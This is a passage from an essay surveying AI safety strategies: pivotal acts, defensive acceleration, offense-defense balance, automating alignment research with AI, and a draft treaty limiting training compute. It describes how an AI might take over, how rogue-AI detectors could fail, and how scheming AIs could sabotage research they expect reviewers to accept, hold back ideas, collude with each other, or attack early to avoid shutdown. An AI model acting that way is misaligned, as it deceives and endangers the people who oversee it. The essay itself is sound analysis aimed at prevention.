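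In an earlier post, Critch argued that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act is dangerous. A laboratory that planned to burn its competitors' chips would frighten them into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. Christiano similarly argues that an AI powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere would also let its owner dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how politics works.

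Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure and gains a network of emitters. These shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI by sending out electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics. Creating this network would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a network would make the world safe, and did not claim that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

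Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a proposal can sound milder simply because its author has left out the details.

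This is a strong objection to the emitters, because dividing the construction among twenty countries doesn't settle what happens if a twenty-first refuses to take part. It is less damaging to the wider idea, because a network with gaps could still lower the risk. Better-secured computers in twenty countries would leave an escaped AI fewer machines to take over, whatever the twenty-first decided. Partial coverage is worthless only if a single surviving rogue AI is enough to doom everyone.

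Commenters on Critch's post also discussed whether the network could work technically. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that accesses computer memory so intensively that neighboring bits flip, which can defeat otherwise flawless software. A commenter who builds hardware and software systems answered that the attacker must know the exact machine and usually has to run a program on it. A computer that runs only code from read-only memory prevents the attacker from doing that, and if three separate computers compare results, two can outvote one that has been corrupted. The commenter knew of no criminal use of Rowhammer in the eight years since researchers discovered it.

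The commenter was less confident about recognizing a rogue AI, since the detector would have to read messages that the AI had written. Another participant said that an overly sensitive detector would shut down harmless computers, while one that wasn't sensitive enough would miss the AI. Engineers would also have to either get the detector right at the start or update it constantly, which would let the AI attack the people and software that supply the updates. The first commenter suggested having a person review every alarm, but pointed out that a detector can fail without anyone hacking it, by missing what it was built to find.

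Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected more generally that each additional institution adds a place where the plan can fail. Committees might also slow down the most careful AI project while careless ones carried on. He compared this to early 2020, when American regulators blocked some COVID-19 tests. Blocking them reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing harmed many more people.

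A participant on the other side complained that the strict definition of a pivotal act excludes worthwhile processes, such as one likely to persuade a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If that process persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers every year, it would persuade about two-thirds of all developers in five years. Bensinger gave pivotal processes a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if anything does, and the other participant gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither had much evidence for these estimates. Bensinger thought AGI would arrive as an invention with abilities unlike those of earlier systems, which would leave little time for many institutions to act.

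### If attackers get better technology, so do defenders

In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. The title stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. When attacking is easier than defending, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes charge and never gives up control.

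Buterin matches his defenses to the ways an AI might take over:

- If it would hack the world's computers, people need secure hardware, software that isolates programs from one another, and code whose correctness they can prove mathematically.
- If it would create a plague, they need filtered air, wastewater monitoring, pocket devices that detect viruses, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make.
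- If it would persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, they need better ways to check claims, such as prediction markets and Community Notes, a system in which social media users add corrections to misleading posts.

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this approach to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In mid-2030, a superintelligent AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the attacker gains extraordinary technology while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are today, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

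Buterin is probably right about technical ability, but installing the equipment could take longer than inventing it. Defenders would have to persuade millions of landlords to renovate, while an AI building factories on empty prairie would not. Buterin concedes that many of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he thinks a world capable of building those factories could also deploy defenses much faster.

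The second-strongest AI also has to be on humanity's side and not too far behind the strongest. Buterin himself writes that defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he thinks a race to put one well-meaning company or country in front could make everyone less safe. His support for spreading AI does not extend to speeding up the most advanced AI, even if developers release it openly.

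Buterin's defenses depend on three further conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, so that one AI can't command every police force and drone. The attacker must not be able to disable all their computers at once, or control public opinion so completely that nobody tries to resist. To help with the last condition, he would give people an AI that runs on their own devices and warns them about manipulation. If time is short, he thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key programmers with it.

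He expects that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But the AI in the scenario already holds a powerful position, which it would risk losing by attacking. A high probability that the attack would partly fail might therefore deter it.

### A pause to buy time for defenses

Besides defenses, Buterin considers in *d/acc* what governments should do if the risk is high and time is short. He does so in response to the criticism of his earlier writing that he found most compelling, which was that AGI might be only three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. That would be too soon for most of his technologies.

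The milder option is legal liability. Courts could make the users, developers and providers of AI pay for the harm it causes. Buterin also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a reason to secure their computers and biology laboratories. If he were convinced that governments needed something stronger, he would give them the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three major international bodies. The same signatures would authorize every chip or none, so governments could not quietly exempt their own militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

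He calls both measures "only temporary stopgaps", since a laptop may be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. Even at the slowest rate of software progress considered earlier, better software and hardware together would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about twenty months and a 99% cut in a little over three years. A real pause would probably last longer, since it would also slow the search for better algorithms.

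In Buterin's plan, the restriction gives people time to build defenses, which reverses the usual relationship between the two. He also supports alignment research, and by July 2025 he was recommending a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

### Defenses outside the AI model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend many of the same defenses without accepting that superintelligence is likely to threaten everyone. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the main protection against misuse can't be an AI's refusal to help. An AI asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a criminal. The criminal might look up an employee's interests, ask the AI only for a friendly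 message about them, and then use that message to steal a password.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put defenses where an attack meets its target. Against phishing, email filters can catch the message, the browser can block the fake website, and the operating system can limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. To protect against biological weapons, suppliers can check who is buying dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these measures also protect against an AI that acts on its own, because it would have to get past the same email filters and supplier checks. People who disagree about whether AI will ever turn against its users can still agree to fund these defenses.

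They also think AI often favors defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. If governments restricted AI too broadly, defenders would lose access to such tools while determined attackers trained their own. This objection is stronger against a general restriction than against Buterin's pause, which would cut off industrial chips for everyone, including attackers.

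Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests partly on a low estimate of the danger. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect an AI that misreads instructions to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by testing systems and examining their internals. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Buterin accepts, for the sake of argument, that there could be a superintelligent attacker, and argues that people could still defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to show that email filters would stop such an attacker, because they doubt one will exist.

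### Defenses that need constant renewal

Whether any of these defenses could provide lasting safety depends on whether it still works as attackers improve. Some defenses work only against a particular trick, so defenders have to update them when somebody invents another. Others block a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

| Defense | What it blocks | What keeps it working |
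|---|---|---|
| Patching known flaws | Hacking through those flaws | New patches as attackers find more flaws |
| Email and scam filters | Messages that resemble known scams | Retraining as scams change |
| DNA-order screening | Orders for sequences recognized as dangerous | Better recognition, and participation by every supplier |
| Software proven correct | Every attack that the proof rules out | A new proof when the code changes, and trustworthy hardware |
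| Clean indoor air | Airborne infection indoors, including by unknown germs | Electricity, filters and lamps |

A measure that blocks a whole class of attacks can permanently remove part of the hazard, while a filter that keeps pace with attackers only holds it steady.

Suppose that ten separate routes to catastrophe each carry a risk of 1% a year. If defenders permanently close one route at the end of each year, the total hazard over all time is 0.55, and humanity has a 58% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If they can't close the last route, the chance of surviving a hundred years is 23%, and it keeps falling after that. If new technology opens one route for every route they close, the hazard stays at 10% a year, and their work only keeps it from rising. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that for successful defenses to add up to lasting safety, defenders must close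 routes faster than new ones open and eventually close nearly all of them.

Defenses against epidemics show how partial measures can add up. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, telling people quickly when they are infected could reduce it another threefold, and even crude improvements to immunity could reduce it by a further factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists commonly estimate that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. None of these measures would stop measles alone, but all three together would reduce that number to between 0.7 and 1.

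If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with a hundred people reaches about a thousand and then stops, but at 1.1 it keeps growing until something else changes. Buterin estimates that the measures together would reduce transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, and with a reduction of only 10, measles would still spread. The individual reductions also multiply only if the measures work independently, and an attacker could design a pathogen that spreads more easily than measles or doesn't travel through the air. He admits that his arguments don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures, against which existing immune defenses might not work.

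Software could become secure in a similar way if developers and attackers had equally good tools. A company can search its code for flaws before releasing it, so attackers would find only the flaws it had missed. Buterin expects this to make cybersecurity strongly favor defenders in the end, though he acknowledges that many experts are more pessimistic. He supports his view with a chart of falling bug rates, but the figures are weak evidence because they come from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. His argument that developers can search first is stronger, but it applies mainly to software that somebody still maintains, and attackers could use new AI tools on old programs for a while.

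A mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. If the specification omits something important, or the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes, an attacker may still get in. Buterin agrees that flaws will remain where people have trouble saying what they want, and in software that isn't critical. But he thinks people can specify simple requirements for the systems that keep them alive, such as that no outsider can take control. Persuasion is harder to defend against, because nobody can prove that a voter or a minister won't be fooled.

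### Why good AGIs might not stop a bad one

Critics also question whether defenders would win even with better technology. The offense-defense balance is the cost of stopping an attack relative to the cost of carrying it out. This ratio can favor attackers even when each defense is cheap. If there are twenty ways to attack and blocking each one costs half as much as using it, a defender who has to block all twenty spends ten times what the attacker spends on one. But a defense built once can work against many attackers, so the ratio improves for defenders when a hundred enemies would all use the same flaw.

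Christiano's free energy matters here again. If unaligned AIs held 1% of the world's resources, everyone else could hold them off even if defense took 99 times as many resources as attack, but only by devoting everything they had to it. In practice, they would want to use most of their resources for other things.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He argued that good AIs may fail to protect people from bad ones, even if the good ones are just as capable. One reason is that a well-behaved AI must respect limits that an attacker can ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that the owners of a defensive AI must obey the law and would be liable for what it did. If a dangerous AI were running on servers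 in another country, a defensive AI might not be allowed to break in and delete it. Governments could change the law, but letting defensive AIs attack computers anywhere in the world would raise again the questions Yudkowsky asked about the immune system.

People also need food, clean water and breathable air, whereas an attacking AI needs electricity and working computers. It could ruin harvests or spread a disease without harming itself, and defenders could not threaten to do the same to it. Its advantage is smaller at first, because people still run the power stations and chip factories. An AI that killed them before it had robots to replace them would soon lose its power supply. Defenders therefore have some time while the AI depends on people, until robots can do those jobs.

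Solving alignment would not necessarily remove the problem, since an aligned AI might obey someone who wants to attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes a world in which many groups own obedient AGIs that can rapidly improve themselves. The first group to attack probably wins, because it can hide while its AI becomes more capable, so each group has a reason to strike before another does. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with no later round in which to punish a player who betrayed the others. Herd later added that the first groups to control AGI would probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread.

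Herd's scenario seriously challenges Buterin's proposal to spread AI widely, but it depends on how easy it is to defend against an attack. If a secret lead of a few months no longer let one group defeat all the others, attacking first would offer much less advantage. Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic problem is that superintelligence would give people power and make it easy for them to develop dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes human control. He argues that much alignment work speeds up those capabilities and does nothing to make the world less vulnerable to them. In his view, alignment without defenses would leave the danger in place.

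Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, has commented that a large civilization equipped with AI would discover dangers first, which favors the defenders. If defenders have 99% of the world's research capacity, and each side's chance of making a discovery first is proportional to its capacity, they would find any given dangerous technology first 99% of the time. But if there are a hundred such technologies, they have only a 37% chance of finding all of them first. With 99.9% of the capacity, the chance rises to 90%. A head start also helps only if it lasts long enough to build a defense, which for an engineered disease could mean manufacturing and distributing equipment to billions of people.

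Some AIs may attack before they are strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. An AI might also overestimate its abilities, or want something short of world domination. Defenders would be more likely to survive an attack like this, and they would learn a lot from it. But Buterin's deterrent could not stop an AI that expects to be deleted next month, since it has no powerful position to protect.

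## The case that bought time lets AI do safety research people can check

A defense that eventually fails could still decide the outcome if people solve alignment while it holds. Human researchers may be too few and too slow to do that. But AI systems could do much of the research, and Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that using them for it is crucial. He wants AI labor to strengthen people's ability to develop new AI safely, to judge how dangerous it is, and to hold back its development when safety requires it ("capability restraint").

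### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith compares two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help developers build more capable AI, which then helps them even more. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already run safely to work on alignment methods, safety tests and defenses. The results let people run more capable systems safely, and those systems do better safety work. The danger is that the capability loop will run faster than the safety loop, until developers have an AI they can't control.

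How long a company can keep its AI within safe limits depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capability research. As an invented example, suppose a company's best AI scores 100 on a capability scale, and the company knows how to run systems safely up to 110. If the AI gains 20 points a year and human researchers raise the safe limit by 5, the AI passes the limit after eight months. If AI labor makes capability research four times as fast but doesn't help safety research, the AI passes the limit after about seven weeks. If AI labor makes both four times as fast, the AI passes the limit after two months, and by then the safety researchers have done only as much as they would have done in eight months without AI. To stay below the limit, the company must either speed up safety research by a factor four times as large as the one for capability research or hold capability research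 back.

Carlsmith's strategy allows for both, but they conflict. As he points out, a company that stops building more capable AI also stops getting AIs that are better at safety research, so the safety loop stalls too.

One participant in a forum exchange about the argument denied that there is a safety loop in the way that there is obviously a capability loop. He saw no reason to think AI would help safety research as much as capability research, and he expected each advance to leave safety further behind. He thought safety was much more likely to gain ground through a pause.

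Another participant replied with a rough estimate for AIs that match the best human experts in nearly every field of research and sincerely try to do good work. Together they would supply about 3 million years of labor per year, with each running at 50 times human speed. If the company gave them a fifth of its resources for safety, they would do in two months what 10,000 top experts do in eight years. He thought this would probably be enough, even with the other four-fifths going to capabilities. The first participant objected that the estimate assumes aligned AIs, which people don't know how to build. The other conceded that people might never get such AIs, and estimated a chance of around 40% that AIs at that level would secretly work against people if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. By the end, they mostly disagreed about how to align the first AI researchers, and much less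 about what those AIs could achieve.

Connor Leahy and others similarly argued in 2024, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to help solve it. MIRI's leaders have held that unaided human researchers aren't intelligent enough to solve alignment, and that people should first enhance human intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith supports careful work on human enhancement, but he thinks a pause of that length would be very hard to achieve, and he would want strong evidence before giving up on AI labor.

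### Useful before it is dangerous

The plan depends on a range of capability that Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AIs in this zone are capable enough to improve safety radically, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He outlines a strategy in five steps:

1. Reach the zone, or create it.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
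3. Get the AIs to apply their abilities to safety.
4. Do a huge amount of safety work with them.
5. Hope that the situation is much better afterwards.

Narrow defenses matter mainly in the first two steps. They raise the capability an AI needs to take over but not the capability it needs to do useful alignment research, which widens the range between the two.

Suppose the zone runs from 120 to 130 on the same invented scale, and developers with AI assistance advance 30 points a year. They cross it in four months. If defenses raise the upper end to 135, crossing takes six months. If developers also slow to 10 points a year, it takes eighteen months. The extra five points add two months at full speed and six months at the slower speed, so defenses add more time when developers also slow down.

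AIs in the zone could widen it further by doing some of the defensive work themselves, such as proving that software is secure, watching for rogue AIs, or developing cheap diagnostic tests for new diseases. Carlsmith expects that having ordinary AI businesses use up the "free energy" that Christiano worries about would also help, but he doubts that this is the best use of safety researchers' effort.

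The zone also affects when people should slow down. If AI makes safety research twenty times as fast there, a month in the zone accomplishes as much as twenty months before it. A government that could persuade companies to stop only briefly would therefore do better to wait until they reach the zone. If it waited too long, however, companies would have AIs that could disempower humanity, and safety would depend on those AIs choosing not to. Carlsmith calls this stage the "spicy zone". He expects that people who build superintelligence will eventually have to enter it and will need to have made real progress on what AIs want by then.

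Carlsmith does not consider this a decisive argument for saving restraint until the zone. A company that races toward disaster while promising to stop at the last moment gives people good reason to doubt that it will. Its competitors will be racing too, and it may not know exactly how close disaster is. Slowing down early may also not leave people less able to slow down later, since governments that have negotiated one slowdown will have inspectors, allies and experience when they need another. And the zone is a frightening place to stop, because the AIs there might be only slightly too weak to take over, and could quickly build stronger ones if someone put them to work on that.

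A commenter on the essay pointed out that Carlsmith's diagrams show a single developer, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. One company might stay in the zone for a year and use the time well, but a less careful competitor might pass through it in a month. Carlsmith replied that he had left this out for simplicity and had discussed the importance of multiple actors elsewhere. The zone can protect everyone only if the other developers also slow down or the careful company's discoveries and defenses reach them in time.

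The zone also might not exist, since AIs might become able to take over before they can do much for safety. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives a reason to expect otherwise. He thinks AI will get better at research gradually, and will suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes in a small way well before it can double the speed of AI research. By the time it can do that, he argues, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

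Christiano concedes that this doesn't remove the problem, since people who can't solve alignment might wonder why AIs would. He claims that Yudkowsky is wrong to expect self-improving AI to bring disaster before it has done much for alignment. But as the example of the company showed, speeding up both kinds of research equally only makes the same race happen faster. Christiano's claim supports the zone's existence better than it supports the hope that people will do enough before they leave it.

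### Checking and generating

Christiano also thinks people will be able to tell whether an AI's contributions to alignment are good. Yudkowsky had argued that they couldn't, and Christiano answered that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. For example, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that colleagues can check in a few weeks. Christiano offered this claim as a matter of practical experience and did not defend it at length.

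If recognizing a good idea were as hard as having it, an approval-bounded AI could save its overseer time but could never lead her to ideas she couldn't have had herself. Even if recognizing good ideas is easier, some of the ideas that alignment needs may look like mistakes to her, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did to top Go players.

The difficulty of checking also limits how much time an AI can save. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. A team that checks everything can then produce at most ten times as much as before, however fast its AI works. If only one in five of the AI's proposals is good, the team has to check five to find a good one, which takes half as long as doing the research. Its output can then at most double.

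The team will also make mistakes. If twenty out of a hundred proposals are good, and the team accepts all of those but also a tenth of the bad ones, it will accept twenty good proposals and eight bad ones. More than a quarter of the research it relies on will be wrong. That may be tolerable when later work exposes the errors, but not when a company is relying on the research to decide whether a dangerous AI is safe to run.

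Yudkowsky objects that people can't foresee the consequences of a plan that depends on something only the AI knows. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner. This person wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered. Yudkowsky argues that people could foresee everything an AI's actions would do only if the AI were much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

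But someone who didn't understand the air conditioner could still build one and feel the cold air. People can often test a design they can't explain, as long as they would survive a failure. Alignment researchers can try many of their methods on AIs too weak to hurt anyone, and Christiano argues that they can learn a lot this way before the first attempt that has to succeed. However, feeling cold air doesn't show whether the machine will leak poison a year later. An alignment method could likewise work on every AI people dare to test and then fail on the first one that could take over.

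Elsewhere in the same post, Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it. He therefore expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, and less than usual on experiments, for some of the highest-level questions. His claim about verification is least reassuring for those questions.

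### Research that experiments cannot settle

Carlsmith gives the most developed reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His goal is an AI that can safely do every intellectual part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, and people could keep supervising it. He argues that building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the AI researcher first and let it help with the rest.

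Experts already judge one another's work, but they rely partly on what they know about the person who did it. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing such a good story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a colleague's honesty only has to look for innocent mistakes. Reviewers who don't know what an AI is trying to do have to examine its work more closely or find out more about the AI.

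AI can help with both tasks. Reviewers could break a hard question into easier ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. To learn about the AI itself, they could train it on easy physics problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check, before trusting it on problems they can't. Carlsmith admits nobody knows how much these methods can achieve. For instance, he doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if AIs broke the job into small pieces and debated each one for them.

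How well people can judge research also depends on its subject. Some capability research is easy to judge because researchers only need to improve a number, such as a model's error rate when it predicts text. Research in biology and physics is harder to judge, but experts have used experiments and mathematics to agree on a great deal. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the same category as biology and physics. To test whether a training method makes an AI less deceptive, researchers can experiment on the AI faster and in more detail than a neuroscientist can study a brain.

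Other alignment questions resemble philosophy or long-range forecasting. Researchers have to decide which dangers to prepare for, what it would mean for an AI to have a goal, and whether test results show that the next system will be safe. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and he thinks they have a fairly weak record of doing this well. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose standards an AI should learn.

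Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, AI researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether a debate helps people find them. They could also train an AI only on text from before a certain date and see how well it forecasts what happened next. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build his AI researcher without a major conceptual breakthrough first, much as they could build an AI that does physics without being physicists. But someone would still have to combine the evidence and decide whether that AI was safe to use, and he acknowledges that this decision is partly conceptual.

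Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues object at this point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a version of the plan in which developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment research and confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, because alignment research involves many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. The developers might then accidentally release a misaligned AI despite seemingly excellent evidence that it was safe.

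Even so, Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, said in an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026 that the broadly similar plans of the leading AI companies could work. His concern was that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

The two loops may also differ in a lasting way. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* noted that revenue, or later the world's output of chips and electricity, gives capability research an objective measure of success. Ultimately, only fallible people can judge whether alignment research has succeeded. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to make its AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment might be final. The commenter concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

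Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also have commercial reasons to find better ways to evaluate AI, since an AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests is also a poor medical researcher. But he recognizes that companies might automate capability research long before medicine, and solve the evaluation problem too late to help with alignment.

### When the AI does not want to help

Checking the research becomes harder if the AI is scheming. An honest AI's mistakes get past a reviewer by chance, but a scheming AI could submit flawed work only when it expected the reviewer to accept it. It could also do well on everything people can check and sabotage the rest, so its good record would no longer be evidence about the work they can't check. It might also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers couldn't tell what was missing by examining the research it submitted. A second AI reviewer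 might not help. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could make a deal with one another at people's expense.

Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem. The AIs that people want to use might not scheme. People might learn to detect or prevent scheming. Or they might get good research out of AIs that are scheming, though he finds this option quite scary and thinks it would require very good ways to check the work. If none of these succeeds, experiments might at least produce evidence that alignment is too hard for now and persuade people to stop.

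An AI capable of helping might also be capable of taking over. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, since it would eventually need to align the more powerful AIs it built for itself. So people will probably have a capable enough AI before they lose control. But it may not be safe to use at that point, so they would still need defenses or confidence in the AI's goals.

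Carlsmith has no clever answer to the practical problems. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. AIs also tend to do well at tasks that companies work hard to teach them, and companies may focus on more profitable tasks than alignment research. Even if an AI could do this research very well, people could run out of time or give it too little computing power. Carlsmith says that people have to make the time and do the work, and that capability restraint remains extremely important.

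### Redirecting AI labor

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, has proposed a plan for the period after AI automates all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said that progress people had expected to take ten years or more might then take one or two years, or even six months. She would use this period, which she calls "crunch time", to move as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. The AIs would work on alignment, fix software flaws, strengthen defenses against disease and help people make better collective decisions.

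Cotra compared this to police using cars to deal with the crimes that cars made possible. But cars spread over decades, and she thinks people may have only about a year. Her plan requires at least six months or so when AIs can transform safety research but people can still control them. It would fail if an AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman in a few days. It could also fail if AIs became brilliant at improving AI but remained poor at everything else, though people might then be able to direct them to build systems with the missing skills. Vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to stockpile however clever the AI is, so she would start now.

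Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an AI nobody fully trusts might be more useful for other kinds of defense than for alignment research, where it would be working on its own loyalty. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have just as much reason to do bad work on vaccines. Limiting an AI to narrow defenses therefore doesn't by itself prevent sabotage. Such work may still be a better first job for an untrusted AI, because people can check a software patch more easily than a theory of how AIs think.

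Cotra sees her plan as compatible with a pause. Companies could put anywhere from none to nearly all of their AI labor into building better AI, and she sees a pause as the low end of that range. Her plan also gives people something to do during a pause. If the step from fully automated research to vastly superhuman AI would otherwise take one year, she would rather stretch it to ten or twenty. But she wants developers to keep moving forward slowly throughout, since a long halt might end in a sudden jump. She thinks it may even be worth making AI somewhat more capable first, if the extra ability is mostly in areas such as disease defense.

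She thought the plan was more likely to fail because companies wouldn't move enough labor to safety research than because alignment is too hard, the reason Wiblin expected her to give. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors would be putting theirs into capabilities. A law requiring companies to spend half their computing power on safety would be hard to enforce, since inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. She also took seriously the possibility that the AIs would be misaligned and help only with building better AI. Even if people noticed and slowed down a great deal, they would then have to do the safety research without AI.

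## The case that bought time must end in a lasting restriction

Cotra and Carlsmith both count on AIs that people can use for safety research before they become too dangerous to run. MIRI's leaders don't expect this to work in any extra time that defenses could provide. They think a delay is worth having only if governments use it to halt the development of superintelligence and keep it halted until somebody knows how to build it safely.

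### From a pivotal act to a treaty

When Yudkowsky wrote his list in 2022, he thought that stopping every other AGI project would require a powerful AI. By 2024, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wanted people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, according to a MIRI strategy update that Carlsmith quotes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, no matter who built it.

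MIRI's governance researchers then drafted a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues keep Yudkowsky's reasoning about competitors. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty relies on the major governments agreeing to stop competitors, whereas Yudkowsky's pivotal act needed an AI strong enough to overcome those governments.

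### What the draft agreement prohibits

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether an AI will have that ability, so Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation instead. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

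| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits would have stopped work that was already routine in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, since many are freely available and no government could recall them, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues call all their numbers guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

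To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Someone trying to evade the limits with a cluster just under that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

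At the declared sites, inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the reported work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training an AI required much faster connections than running one, so slow connections would let a company serve its customers but not train a successor.

New chips would be fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Small collections of existing chips would be harder to find. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government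 could also sabotage the search in its own country.

### Why a limit on chips would decay

Suppose the first dangerous AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods, ten thousand times the treaty's limit. If researchers keep reducing the computation needed by a factor of three each year, training that AI will take less than the limit in a little over eight years. Four years later, it will take too little computation to be monitored.

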